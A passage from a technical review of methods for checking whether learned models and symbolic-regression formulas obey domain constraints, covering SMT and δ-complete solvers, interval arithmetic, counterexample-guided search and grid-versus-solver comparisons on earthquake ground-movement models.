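Verification needs less than the full decomposition, because one counterexample is enough to disprove the constraint. In theory this makes the worst case singly exponential, but Ábrahám and colleagues report that nobody had implemented an algorithm that achieves this in general. Practical solvers save work by using failed attempts to rule out other points. NLSAT, by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura, picks a value for one variable at a time. When the values picked so far lead to a contradiction, it finds a region that fails for the same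 reason and excludes all of it. Ábrahám and colleagues build on a similar idea. Their algorithm collects failing regions, which may overlap, until they cover the whole space or a test point is a solution.

These methods do well on many practical problems. SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) gives results from a yearly solver competition that allowed 20 minutes for each of 3,104 polynomial problems. The winner, a solver built on Z3, solved 2,813 of them, averaging about 19 seconds each. Linear problems are easier. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), where some problems also involve unspecified functions, the best solver solved 539 of 541 in about 1.5 seconds each. But the problems in these competitions mostly come from other software, so the success rates may not hold for learned models.

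### Interval arithmetic and splitting

Interval arithmetic is a cheaper sound method. It evaluates the formula once, with a range in place of each input, and returns a range that contains every possible output. The basic rules are:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

For the pole formula on [0.1, 0.5], the denominator lies in [−0.4037, −0.0037], so the extra term is between −0.0271 and −0.0002. Adding x, which is at least 0.1, gives an output of at least 0.0729. One evaluation therefore proves the constraint on this domain without finding roots. Haider and colleagues note that bounding a formula this way takes less computation than measuring its error on the data, which requires one evaluation per data point.

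The bounds are often too wide because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. For x between 0 and 1, both x and 1 − x lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds x(1 − x) by [0, 1]. But x and 1 − x cannot both be 1, and the true range is [0, 0.25]. An upper bound of 1 is therefore too loose to prove the constraint x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3, even though the constraint holds.

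Splitting the domain tightens the bound because x varies less within each piece. For example, on the piece from 0.4375 to 0.5, x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x is at most 0.5625, so their product is at most 0.5 × 0.5625 = 0.28125.

| Equal pieces | Highest bound on any piece | Proves x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | 0.375 | no |
| 8 | 0.3125 | no |
| 16 | 0.28125 | yes |

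A solver can save effort by splitting only the pieces it has not settled, a method called branch and bound. Here the outer quarters pass at once, with a bound of 0.25, and only the middle needs pieces as small as a sixteenth, so eight pieces of unequal size are enough. Like a grid, branch and bound can need exponentially more pieces as inputs are added, so skipping the settled ones matters most when there are several inputs.

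Splitting the domain never proves the tighter bound x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25, although it is true. With n equal pieces (n even), the highest bound is 0.25 + 1/(2n), which is always above 0.25. Rewriting the formula as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² lets a single evaluation prove the bound, because x now occurs only once. The square lies in [0, 0.25], so the output does too.

Intervals can also prove that a constraint fails. On the piece from 0.50355 to 0.50365, the pole formula's output is at most −0.16, so every point in the piece is a counterexample. Intervals can neither prove nor refute the constraint on a piece that contains the pole, however small the piece is, because the denominator's range includes zero and the output has no finite bounds.

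### Formulas with sine and exponentials

Symbolic regression often produces formulas with sines, exponentials or logarithms, which polynomial methods cannot handle. No algorithm can decide every query that involves sine, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Formulas with sine can therefore express any question about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer all of those questions. For formulas with exponentials but no sine, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that an algorithm can decide every query if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

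This proof of undecidability requires an unbounded range of x, so it doesn't apply to input domains, which are bounded. Even on a bounded domain, though, a numerical solver can fail to reach an answer where a model exactly touches the constraint's limit. Computing enough digits can show that two numbers differ, but no finite number of digits can show that they are equal.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get round this by allowing a small error on one side. The user chooses a positive tolerance δ. The δ-weakening of a query relaxes each condition by that amount, so that g(x) = 0 becomes |g(x)| ≤ δ, and g(x) > 0 becomes g(x) > −δ. A δ-complete solver then gives one of two answers:

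- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original query has no solution. This answer is exact.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the weakened query has a solution. The original query may or may not have one.

If the original has no solution but the weakened query does, the solver may give either answer.

Gao and colleagues prove that such a solver exists for bounded domains by describing one that checks a grid. For the condition g(x) = 0, the solver uses a grid so fine that g changes by less than δ/4 between any input and its nearest grid point, and it computes g at each grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value is less than δ/2 from zero, the true value there is within 5δ/8 of zero, so the weakened query has a solution. If all computed values are at least δ/2 from zero, the true values at the grid points are at least 3δ/8 from zero. Everywhere else g is then at least δ/8 from zero, so the original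 query has no solution. Like the covering argument with a Lipschitz constant, the proof depends on a known limit on how fast the function changes, so every function in the query must be defined on the whole closed domain, which rules out a pole.

A grid this fine would usually be far too large, so practical solvers use intervals. *dReal* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) presents an open-source solver that handles polynomials, trigonometric functions and exponentials. Such solvers alternate between pruning and splitting. Suppose the condition is x = y², with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. Any y above 2 would put x above 4, outside its range, so the solver prunes y to [0, 2]. When pruning stops making progress, the solver splits the box formed by the remaining intervals and continues with the parts. If pruning empties every box, the answer is "unsatisfiable". If a box shrinks below a set size and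 still cannot be ruled out, the answer is "δ-satisfiable".

The default tolerance in dReal is 0.001, and the pole formula shows what this can do. To the left of the pole, the weakened query is

x(x − 0.5037) + 0.0001 > −0.001

which x = 0.502 satisfies. A δ-complete solver may therefore report 0.502 as a solution, but f(0.502) is about 0.44, so the constraint holds there. This is why every reported solution has to be checked in the original formula. On [0.1, 0.5] the left-hand side is never above −0.00175, so even the weakened query has no solution and the solver must answer "unsatisfiable". With a tolerance of 0.002 it would no longer have to.

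A smaller tolerance helps when the constraint holds with some margin, but it cannot guarantee a proof when the model touches the limit. For example, sin(x) ≤ 1 holds for every x. With tolerance δ, the solver weakens the negation, sin(x) > 1, to sin(x) > 1 − δ, which x = π/2 satisfies for every positive δ. If the constraint is sin(x) ≤ 1.01 instead, a tolerance of 0.001 guarantees a proof.

Helal, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Verifying Exact Conditions for Implementations of Density Functional Approximations*, build the recheck into their tool. It verifies formulas that chemists and physicists use to approximate the energy of interacting electrons, some of them with over 1,000 operations. The tool proceeds as follows:

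1. Run dReal on the negated condition over a box of inputs, with a limit of two hours.
2. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", record the condition as proved on this box and stop.
3. If dReal reports a solution, put it into the original condition. Record a counterexample if it breaks the condition, and an inconclusive result if it does not.
4. Unless the box was proved, halve it along every input and repeat the procedure on each part, down to a size of about 0.05.

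Without the splitting, dReal ran out of time for most pairs of formula and condition, even with 24 hours for each. The tool also keeps splitting after it finds a real counterexample, so it produces a map of where the condition holds, fails or is still undecided.

Undecidability in general does not make every individual query hard. Edwards and colleagues give the example of

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 1.5

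which is a very small neural network. (The function tanh is built from exponentials and rises from −1 to 1.) The query whether g is negative for some x ≥ 0 is unsatisfiable, and the lowest value in that range is about 0.18, at x = 0. The choice of domain matters here, since g does become negative once x falls below about −0.18.

dReal relies on numerical algorithms that could contain errors, so a user may want independent evidence for an "unsatisfiable" result. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, convert the solver's steps into a logical proof that a separate program can check. They used this method to prove many of the inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

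### Two ways to encode monotonicity

The most direct query for monotonicity contains two copies of the model, one for each input in the pair. For the rule that stronger shaking must not lower the score, the solver looks for a depth, a distance, a slope and two levels of shaking p₁ ≤ p₂ with

f(depth, distance, slope, p₁) > f(depth, distance, slope, p₂)

This doubles the size of the formula and adds a variable. For a tree ensemble, the solver has to consider pairs of boxes instead of single boxes. For polynomials, the extra variable can greatly increase the solving time, because the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

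Kumar's two-copy query took 480 seconds to prove the rule for an ensemble trained to be monotone. He then proved it much faster by checking each tree separately. This is enough because the score is a sum over the trees, and a sum cannot fall if none of its terms falls. All 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total. If a tree fails its check, the ensemble may still be monotone, because another tree's output may rise by more than the failing tree's output falls. Finding a violation can also be much quicker than proving that there is none. For an ensemble trained without the monotonicity requirement, the solver returned a counterexample within a second.

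For smooth formulas the alternative is to check the sign of the derivative. The parallel resistor formula r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) shows both encodings. Its derivative with respect to r₁ is

r₂² / (r₁ + r₂)²

A violation would require this to be negative, which is impossible for a ratio of squares. With two copies, a violation would be a pair r₁ ≤ r₁′ with

r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂) > r₁′r₂ / (r₁′ + r₂)

Multiplying out and cancelling reduces this to r₁ > r₁′, which contradicts r₁ ≤ r₁′. Both queries are unsatisfiable, but the second takes more algebra even for this short formula.

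The derivative has a further advantage with interval methods and δ-complete solvers. The two-copy query allows the two inputs to be equal, in which case the outputs are equal too. Equal outputs only just fail the strict inequality, so they satisfy the weakened query for any tolerance, and a δ-complete solver may return "δ-satisfiable" for every model, monotone or not. The user can avoid this by searching only for drops larger than a chosen amount, but the proof then doesn't rule out smaller drops. With the derivative, a model whose slope stays above the tolerance can be proved monotone without this gap, although flat stretches may still lead to a "δ-satisfiable" result.

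Differentiating a formula is mechanical. Helal and colleagues do it with a computer algebra program, which avoids the error of estimating slopes from neighbouring grid points. However, the derivative can be much longer than the original formula, and the input occurs in it more often, which widens the interval bounds.

The derivative test also requires the model to be defined on the whole domain. Reversing the sign of the extra term in the pole formula gives x − 0.0001/(x − 0.5037), whose derivative is above 1 wherever it exists. But the output jumps at the pole, falling from 1.50 at x = 0.5036 to −0.50 at x = 0.5038. A two-copy query would find this pair, whereas the derivative query is unsatisfiable. The user therefore first has to prove, with a separate query, that no denominator in the formula can be zero.

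## What happens when formulas are checked while they are being learned?

Checking formulas during learning can steer the search, whereas checking a finished formula can only accept or reject it. The search can replace candidates that break a constraint with candidates that obey it. The check must be fast, because a search can evaluate many candidates. In the experiments of Kubalík and colleagues, one run evaluated about 100,000, so a check that took one second per candidate would have added more than a day. Researchers have built three kinds of check into symbolic regression: an SMT solver, evaluation at chosen points, and interval arithmetic.

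### Counterexamples as new training data

In a counterexample-guided loop, a learner fits a model, and a solver then searches for an input where the model breaks the constraint. If the solver finds such an input, called a counterexample, the learner refits the model to account for it. The loop ends when the solver proves that no counterexample is left. The idea comes from program synthesis, in which software writes a program to meet a specification.

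Regression adds a difficulty because a counterexample is only an input, while a training example also needs an output. A solver can show that (r₁ + r₂)/4 is too large for resistors of 2 and 18 ohms, but the constraint does not determine the correct value, 1.8 ohms.

Scott, Panju and Ganesh (2020), in *LGML*, solve this with an oracle, which supplies the correct output for any input on request. Their system adds the counterexample and its correct output to the training data. To get the most out of each request, it looks for the input where the model breaks the constraint by the largest amount. It uses the solver to search for a violation larger than a small tolerance, then doubles the tolerance until the solver proves that there is none. For example, if the solver finds a violation above 0.32 but none above 0.64, the largest one lies between these values, and the system repeatedly halves the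 interval to locate it.

In their main experiment, a neural network with two hidden layers of three units had to learn the sine function. The constraint was

f(x)² + f′(x)² = 1

which holds for the sine because its derivative is the cosine. After 30 rounds the network had seen 32 training points, and its typical error on 10,000 test points was 0.037. A network trained without the loop had a larger error even with 100,000 points.

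The cosine and the constant 1 also satisfy the constraint, so only the oracle's correct outputs could lead the network to the sine. Engineers have an oracle when they can run another laboratory test, but not when they study the Christchurch earthquake, which nobody can repeat with stronger shaking.

### Counterexamples without a known output

Counterexample-driven symbolic regression, the method of Błądek and Krawiec, needs no oracle. It stores each counterexample as an incomplete test, which has an input but no output. A candidate passes an incomplete test if it obeys the constraints at that input, whatever value it gives. One generation of the search works as follows:

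1. Evaluate every candidate on the training examples and on the incomplete tests collected so far.
2. Count how many tests each candidate passes. To pass a training example, its output must be within 5% of the recorded one.
3. Send a candidate to the solver Z3 if it passes at least a share α of these tests.
4. If Z3 finds a counterexample, set it aside as a new incomplete test.
5. At the end of the generation, add the new tests to the collection and drop any duplicates. All candidates in a generation therefore face the same tests.
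6. Select the better candidates and produce the next generation from them.

Suppose the training data contain only pairs of resistors that differ by a few per cent, and the constraint is that the result must not exceed either resistance. The candidate (r₁ + r₂)/4 fits these data, so it goes to the solver, which might return the counterexample (2, 18). From then on, every candidate must give at most 2 ohms for this pair. The formula r₁/2 also fits the data and passes the new test, since it gives 1 ohm. But the solver can refute it with (18, 2), where it gives 9 ohms. The correct formula gives 1.8 ohms for both pairs, so it passes both tests.

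The threshold α keeps the solver from checking formulas that don't fit the data well enough. Błądek and Krawiec tried values of 0.75 and 1. The final formulas satisfied about as many constraints with either value, but the test error was much lower with α = 1, which admits only candidates that pass every test.

The search continues after a proof, because a later formula may have a smaller error. The run stops when the best error on a separate validation set has not improved for 25 generations, and it returns the formula with the lowest validation error. This rule depends only on the error, so the returned formula may break a constraint even if the solver has verified other formulas during the run.

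#### Weighing constraints against errors

The search also needs a rule for how much a failed constraint counts. In the simpler version, a candidate's score is the sum of its squared errors, plus 1 for every incomplete test it fails. This makes the constraints almost irrelevant when the outputs are large numbers. An error of 10 on a single training example adds 100 to the score, as much as failing a hundred incomplete tests.

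The alternative, lexicase selection, avoids adding the two together. It goes through the tests in random order and discards the candidates that do badly on each, until one is left. If the next test is a counterexample, it discards every candidate that fails, unless all of them fail.

Błądek and Krawiec also tried turning each whole constraint into a single test. The solver has to check every candidate against every constraint, including candidates that fit the data badly. A problem with 300 training examples has at most seven such tests, so lexicase selection would start with one of them about 2% of the time (ignoring the stored counterexamples). Giving each of these tests five times the weight raises that share to about 10%.

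### What the solver achieved

Błądek and Krawiec tested the method on known physical laws, such as gravity and parallel resistors, and on standard regression problems for which they wrote constraints. Each of these benchmarks had 500 examples, split into 300 for training, 75 for validation and 125 for testing. Most came in two versions, one exact and one with 1% noise. The formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

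The version that satisfied the most constraints combined lexicase selection with the more heavily weighted whole-constraint tests. On average, 42% of its runs returned a formula that met every constraint in the benchmark. The extra emphasis on constraints significantly raised its test error compared with the lexicase version without whole-constraint tests.

The solver's share of the running time depended strongly on the version:

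| Version | Solver's share of the running time |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples only, α = 1 | about 0.1 |
| Counterexamples only, α = 0.75 | about 0.3 |
| Whole-constraint tests, scores added up | about 0.9 |
| Whole-constraint tests, lexicase selection | about 0.3 |

The last figure is lower than 0.9 because lexicase selection is itself slow, not because the solver did less work. All versions were much slower than ordinary regression methods.

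#### Comparison with ordinary learners

Błądek and Krawiec also compared their method with learners that do not use the constraints, including random forests, neural networks and kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training inputs. Some of these models contain logarithms or trigonometric functions, which the solver could not handle, so they had to use sampled checks for all methods, with 41 points for one input, 121 for two, 343 for three and 1,024 for six. For the formulas from their own method, the sampled check gave results close to those of formal verification. This suggests that sampling is fairly reliable for short arithmetic formulas, but it does not show how many violations the check missed in the other models. For example, a random forest's prediction could drop slightly between the points of a grid with seven values per input, and the check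 would not detect it.

On average, both random forests and kernel ridge regression satisfied a larger share of the constraints than the best versions of the solver-based method. This is because 34 of the constraints were symmetries or bounds, on which ordinary learners did better, while only 12 were monotonicity constraints or equalities at a point, on which the solver-based method did better. For example, ordinary learners did poorly on the constraints that gravitational force increases with each mass and that a function is exactly zero at the origin. They also did poorly on one of the bounds, the rule that two resistors in parallel have no more resistance than either alone.

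Part of the advantage on monotonicity may come from Błądek and Krawiec's strict definition, which no random forest can satisfy.

On any one benchmark, an ordinary learner met all the constraints either in every run or in none. The solver-based method had the highest average rate of meeting all the constraints, and its successes were spread more evenly over the benchmarks.

Results were mixed on the one real dataset, which covers 209 computer processors. The task is to predict a processor's performance score from six specifications. The score must not be negative, or fall when the processor's cycle gets shorter or its cache gets larger. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another as XGBoost does, satisfied all three constraints, as did four other ordinary learners. The versions of the solver-based method satisfied between 25% and 89% of them on average. Gradient boosting overfitted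 badly, with a mean squared error of 96 on the training data and 2,300 on the test data, but many versions of the solver-based method only matched its test error.

Błądek and Krawiec then replaced the cycle length with its reciprocal, the clock frequency. The ordinary learners' test errors now ranged from 2,400 to 18,000, while the solver-based method's stayed between 3,100 and 5,400. The ordinary learners still satisfied about the same share of constraints as before, and only their accuracy got worse. Błądek and Krawiec conclude that these learners had met the constraints by chance, but the experiment is better evidence that the solver-based method can cope with a harder form of the problem.

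### Checking candidates at points

Evaluating a candidate formula at a few points takes much less computation than calling a solver. In *Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms*, Ashok, Scott and colleagues (2020) check constraints only at the current data points and at boundary points, such as inputs where one variable is zero. They avoid a solver because deciding whether a formula obeys a constraint can be very slow, and for some classes of formula no algorithm can decide this in every case.

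The method uses the constraints in two ways, one of which is to score candidate formulas. Each candidate's score combines its error on the data with its largest violation of each constraint at the data points. For example, the candidate r₁ + r₂ for parallel resistors breaks the rule that the result is zero when either resistance is zero. It is off by 12 at (12, 0) and by 800 at (800, 0), so the score uses 800.

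The constraints can also produce new training examples. If 3 and 6 ohms give 2 ohms, and the best current candidate is not symmetric, the method adds the example that 6 and 3 ohms also give 2. The symmetry constraint determines the output, so the method needs no oracle. A bound allows many values, so it cannot determine an output, but it can still affect the score.

Ashok and colleagues tested this on 16 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. In 15 attempts per equation, their method found 5 of the 16 at least once. A plain genetic algorithm with the same number of data points found none. The added examples also helped commercial programs. Eureqa needed 21 random points to find the resistor formula but only 8 points from the augmented data. TuringBot needed one point for that formula with either kind of data, but for most of the other equations it needed fewer points with the augmented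 data. Producing the extra data took about four seconds on average.

A formula that exactly matches the true law satisfies the constraints everywhere, because the law does. Researchers can check for a match when they test the method on known laws, but someone looking for an unknown law has nothing to compare the result with. Ashok and colleagues list the lack of proof among their limitations and suggest a solver as one remedy. They also point out that every new example is a transformation of an old one, which limits the variety of the data. A violation far from the data and the boundaries can therefore go undetected throughout the search.

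#### The case against solvers

Kubalík and colleagues considered using a solver but chose to check constraints at sampled points, for three reasons. Solver queries take a lot of computation. Most solvers accept only formulas that use the four arithmetic operations, and those that accept sines and logarithms are very slow on larger formulas. A solver that works with a tolerance can also report a violation that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

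The running times that Błądek and Krawiec report partly support the first objection, although the solver took only a tenth of the time in their fastest version. Their restriction to arithmetic supports the second. The third is overstated for δ-complete solvers such as dReal, whose "unsatisfiable" answers are exact.

#### Constraint samples

Kubalík and colleagues instead represent each constraint by a set of points, which they call constraint samples. For monotonicity in the magnet problem, a sample is a pair of positions less than 0.0001 metres apart. The search begins with 60 to 90 samples, drawn at random from the whole input domain, and adds new random ones every second generation.

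Each candidate gets two scores, its mean squared error on the data and its mean squared violation at the constraint samples. The method keeps these scores separate and prefers a candidate if every candidate that beats it on one score is worse on the other. The result is a set of formulas, some more accurate on the data and others closer to satisfying the constraints.

The formulas are weighted sums of simpler terms. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights that best fit the data, regardless of the constraints. Kubalík and colleagues instead propose changing the weights at random and keeping a change only if it improves one score without making the other worse.

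They ran each version 50 times on three problems and counted the runs that produced an acceptable formula:

| Problem | Data points | Initial constraint samples | Acceptable, no constraints | Acceptable, least squares | Acceptable, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel resistors | 10 | 60 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Force of an electromagnet | 858 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Air pressure in a fermenter | 756 | 80 | 13 | 42 | 49 |

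An acceptable formula for the resistors had to stay close to a known reference formula at 40,000 points, and one for the magnet had to do so at 30,000. The fermenter has no reference formula, so an acceptable formula had to satisfy every constraint at 40,000 grid points. These checks are much denser than those used during the search, so a few dozen well-spread samples can evidently help a lot. But all of these checks only sample the domain, and none of the 16 resistor formulas in the last column satisfied the constraints perfectly or matched the true law.

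The counts also somewhat overstate the new method's success. A run counted as a success if any formula in its final set was acceptable, and for two of the problems the choice relied on the reference formula. A user with real data would have to pick one formula from the set without a reference.

Kubalík and colleagues call the choice of constraint samples an open issue, because a formula that passes at all of them may still fail elsewhere. They suggest placing new samples near those that are hardest for the current candidates to satisfy, choosing the samples that most candidates fail, or filling the largest gaps in the domain. They also cite earlier work by Błądek and Krawiec, who found counterexamples more useful than random points. Solvers are good at producing counterexamples, so sampled tests and formal proof could complement each other.

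### Interval bounds on every candidate

Interval arithmetic is fast enough to run on every candidate formula, and a formula that passes satisfies the constraint over the whole domain. Kronberger and colleagues introduced shape-constrained symbolic regression, which uses interval arithmetic to bound the candidates and their derivatives. For candidates that fail, they compared discarding them during selection with keeping them in a second population, where they can continue to evolve separately from those that pass.

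On 19 synthetic problems and four real ones, both versions found formulas that met the constraints, but ordinary symbolic regression did not. The constrained formulas had larger errors on both the training and test data.

The wide bounds offer one possible explanation, because they can exclude good formulas. Haider notes that interval arithmetic can give exact bounds when every variable occurs only once. In the resistor formula

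r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

each variable occurs twice. For resistances from 1 to 20 ohms, the numerator lies between 1 and 400 and the denominator between 2 and 40, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 200 ohms. The true maximum is 10. A rule that the result must not exceed 20 ohms would therefore eliminate the correct law. But the same law in the form

1 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)

contains each variable once, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range, from 0.5 to 10.

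Derivatives make this worse. The standard rule for differentiating a quotient gives the slope with respect to r₁ as

(r₂(r₁ + r₂) − r₁r₂) / (r₁ + r₂)²

The two products in the numerator lie between 2 and 800 and between 1 and 400, so the lower bound on their difference is −398. The check would reject the true law for not being monotone, although the numerator simplifies to r₂², which is always positive. Genetic programming produces many versions of the same formula, and whether a correct one survives can depend on how it is written.

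#### Optimistic and pessimistic checks compared

Interval arithmetic is a pessimistic check and sampling is an optimistic one. Haider says that pessimistic checks often discard valid formulas. In *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression*, Haider, De França and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of check on several problems with noise added to the data, and measured how well the resulting formulas predicted, including outside the range of the data.

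The optimistic check gave better predictions outside the range of the data, and the pessimistic check did better when the noise was high. Perhaps the pessimistic check's wide bounds tend to exclude complicated formulas that would otherwise fit the noise, but also exclude some good formulas when the data are cleaner. A sound check is therefore not always the better choice for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions.

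A strict check can also prevent the search from finding a good formula, because a candidate that breaks a constraint may be only one change away from a valid one. In *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression*, Haider, Bachinger and colleagues (2025) therefore replace rejection with a penalty that grows during the run. The search can explore formulas that break constraints early on, and the penalty later forces it towards valid ones. They also look at ways to keep the population varied, so that the search does not stall before it finds a valid formula.

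### Proving the structure before fitting the constants

Two systems from 2026 check a formula's structure before fitting its constants. One successful proof then covers every value the constants may take, so the system does not have to repeat the proof when the fit changes.

The first system, *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to write a candidate formula as a short program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the verifier cannot prove that the program meets the constraints, the language model receives the parts that failed and tries again. The system fits the constants to the data only after the proof succeeds.

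One of its test problems is to recover f(x) = √(1.23x) from noisy data for x ≥ 0. The constraints are two lower bounds:

- f(x) ≥ x^0.8 for x up to 1
- f(x) ≥ √x for x from 1 upwards

The language model first proposed ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this. If both constants are 0, for example, the output is 0 everywhere, which breaks the constraints at x = 1. A later proposal was

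f(x) = a·x^d, with a from 1 to 1.5 and d from 0.5 to 0.8

The proof splits the domain at x = 1. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger power, so x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Because a is at least 1, both bounds also hold for a·x^d. The fit then gave a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

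Small neural networks produce the two constants, and a wrapper moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Training therefore cannot invalidate the proof. The method also avoids the solvers' difficulty with powers and sines. The verifier does not have to calculate x^d, because the user supplies rules about powers, such as the two in the proof above. The system does not check these rules, so the guarantee holds only if they are correct.

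SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 of 35 problems, each with 600 noisy training points and 400 test points. The comparison methods do not verify their formulas. Formulas from PySR, which uses genetic programming, broke the constraints on 22 of the 35 problems. Those from LLM-SR, in which a language model proposes formulas, broke them on 11 problems at 5% noise and 12 at 10%. These counts cover only violations at the test points, so the true numbers may be higher.

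SEVerA's formulas were also more accurate on the problems where the other method's formula had passed:

| Comparison | Noise | SEVerA's error | Other method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 5% | 0.059 | 0.311 |
| PySR | 10% | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| LLM-SR | 5% | 0.020 | 0.158 |
| LLM-SR | 10% | 0.021 | 0.158 |

(The errors are normalised mean squared errors on the test data.)

The constraints probably account for some of this accuracy. In the worked example they contain √x, which is a strong hint at the answer, and a method could use such a hint without proving anything.

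#### A proof if possible, 400 points if not

*Read Before You Fit* (Banerjee, Rahman and Wachs, 2026) presents the second system, P2C, which is designed for learning differential equations in biology. These equations describe how fast quantities change, such as the number of immune cells during inflammation. The measurements are often few and noisy, but the scientific literature describes the mechanisms in words. P2C uses a language model to turn these descriptions into constraints. For example, a statement that one substance stimulates another becomes the constraint that the growth rate of the second must increase with the amount of the first.

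A language model then proposes equations, and SymPy, a computer algebra program, checks them against the constraints. Suppose the proposed growth rate is

ax / (1 + bx)

where x is the amount of the stimulating substance and a and b are unknown positive constants. Its derivative is a/(1 + bx)², which is positive for all permitted values. If the text also says that the effect levels off, SymPy can confirm this too, because the rate approaches a/b as x grows.

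The sign of a derivative can be hard to determine algebraically. For example, x² − xy + y² is positive for all positive x and y, but a method that checks only the signs of the terms cannot establish this because one term is negative. When SymPy cannot determine the sign, P2C evaluates the derivative at 400 random points, also using random positive values for the constants. It accepts the equation if the derivative has the required sign at every point. Banerjee, Rahman and Wachs state that this is numerical evidence, not a proof.

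If an equation satisfies the constraint at all 400 sampled points, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it violates the constraint on no more than about 0.75% of points. This bound holds for one equation chosen before the check, but a search tries many. An equation that violates the constraint on 0.5% of points has a 13% chance of passing, and if the search proposes ten such equations, the chance that at least one passes is about 76%. Every sampled check inside a learning loop has this weakness. Checking the final equation on a fresh set of points would reduce the risk, because the search could not have used those points to select it.

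Fitting can also invalidate an algebraic proof that a formula satisfies a constraint. If the best value for a constant is zero, the corresponding term disappears, and the constraint may have depended on that term. P2C therefore removes such terms from the selected model and verifies it again. If the model fails, P2C takes the next best one.

Banerjee, Rahman and Wachs compared P2C with three other methods based on language models, using four published models of inflammation and immune regulation. To judge the structure of an equation separately from its constants, they refitted the constants on noise-free data and measured the remaining error. P2C had the lowest error on only one of the four models with clean data, on three at the lower noise level, and on all four at the higher one.

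Removing the stage that extracts the constraints made the results worse on every model. On the hardest one, the error rose from 0.499 to 1.397 with clean data and from 1.095 to 13.096 with noisy data. This is good evidence that the constraints help when data are poor. But the experiment removed the algebraic proofs and the 400-point checks together, so it cannot show whether the proofs led to better equations than sampling alone would have.

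## Do a grid search and a proof agree when both are run on the same model?

Published comparisons have produced mixed results. For a tree ensemble that predicts ground movement, a solver took a fifth of a second to find a violation that a grid of 1.6 billion points had missed. For formulas used in quantum chemistry, the solver's results never contradicted the grid's, but the solver ran out of time on 11 of 31 problems. The size of the regions where violations occur probably explains much of the difference. The tree ensemble's violation lies in a thin sliver of the domain, whereas those the solver confirmed in the chemistry formulas cover broad regions.

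### Four rules for ground movement

Kumar trained several models on the Christchurch sites and checked them against four rules:

- **Groundwater:** no prediction of spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers a site's score.
- **Distance:** no prediction of spreading more than 2.5 km from a riverbank if the shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule again, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

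Any model that obeys the distance rule also obeys the flat-ground rule. Kumar includes the flat-ground rule, the weaker of the two, to see whether a violation persists where the ground is least likely to move.

The input domain covers groundwater depths from 0.37 to 6.05 metres, distances up to 3.29 km, slopes up to 10.5% and shaking from 0.33 to 0.57 g. All but two of the 7,291 sites lie inside it. Some of the models had to be monotone in certain inputs, a constraint the training software can enforce.

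| Model | Forced to be monotone in | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | nothing | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | fails | proved | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | nothing | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | shaking | fails | proved | fails | fails | 70.5% |
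| Explainable boosting machine | all four inputs | fails | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

The last model only just breaks the groundwater rule. At a depth of 5.003 metres it gives a 50.3% probability of spreading.

None of these models satisfies all four rules, and those that satisfy the shaking rule are 10 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained model of the same kind. For comparison, a model that always predicts "no spreading" satisfies every rule and is right at 58% of the sites.

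Most of the lost accuracy comes from the shaking rule. Forcing the boosting machine to be monotone in shaking lowers accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three inputs as well lowers it by only 3.3 more. Part of that loss may come from the Christchurch sites that shook strongly without spreading, a pattern that might not recur elsewhere.

Enforcing the other three rules need not reduce accuracy much. Kumar mentions clamping, which here would mean capping the score at zero wherever a rule forbids a prediction of spreading. None of the four training sites covered by the distance rule had spreading, so a cap there cannot turn a correct prediction on the training data into a wrong one. The caps also would not break the shaking rule in a monotone model, because the distance cap lowers scores only at weak shaking and the groundwater cap applies equally at every level of shaking.

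### How the grid missed the violation

Kumar compared a grid search with the solver on the unconstrained XGBoost model, using the distance and flat-ground rules. Each grid had the same number of evenly spaced values for every input. The last column of the table below follows from the grid spacing.

| Values per input | Points in the grid | Points where the distance rule applies | Time | First distance tested beyond 2.5 km |
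|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 810,000 | 18,900 | under 0.1 s | 2.609 km |
| 50 | 6.25 million | 150,000 | 0.1 s | 2.551 km |
| 100 | 100 million | 2.16 million | 1.7 s | 2.526 km |
| 150 | 506 million | 10.5 million | 17 s | 2.517 km |
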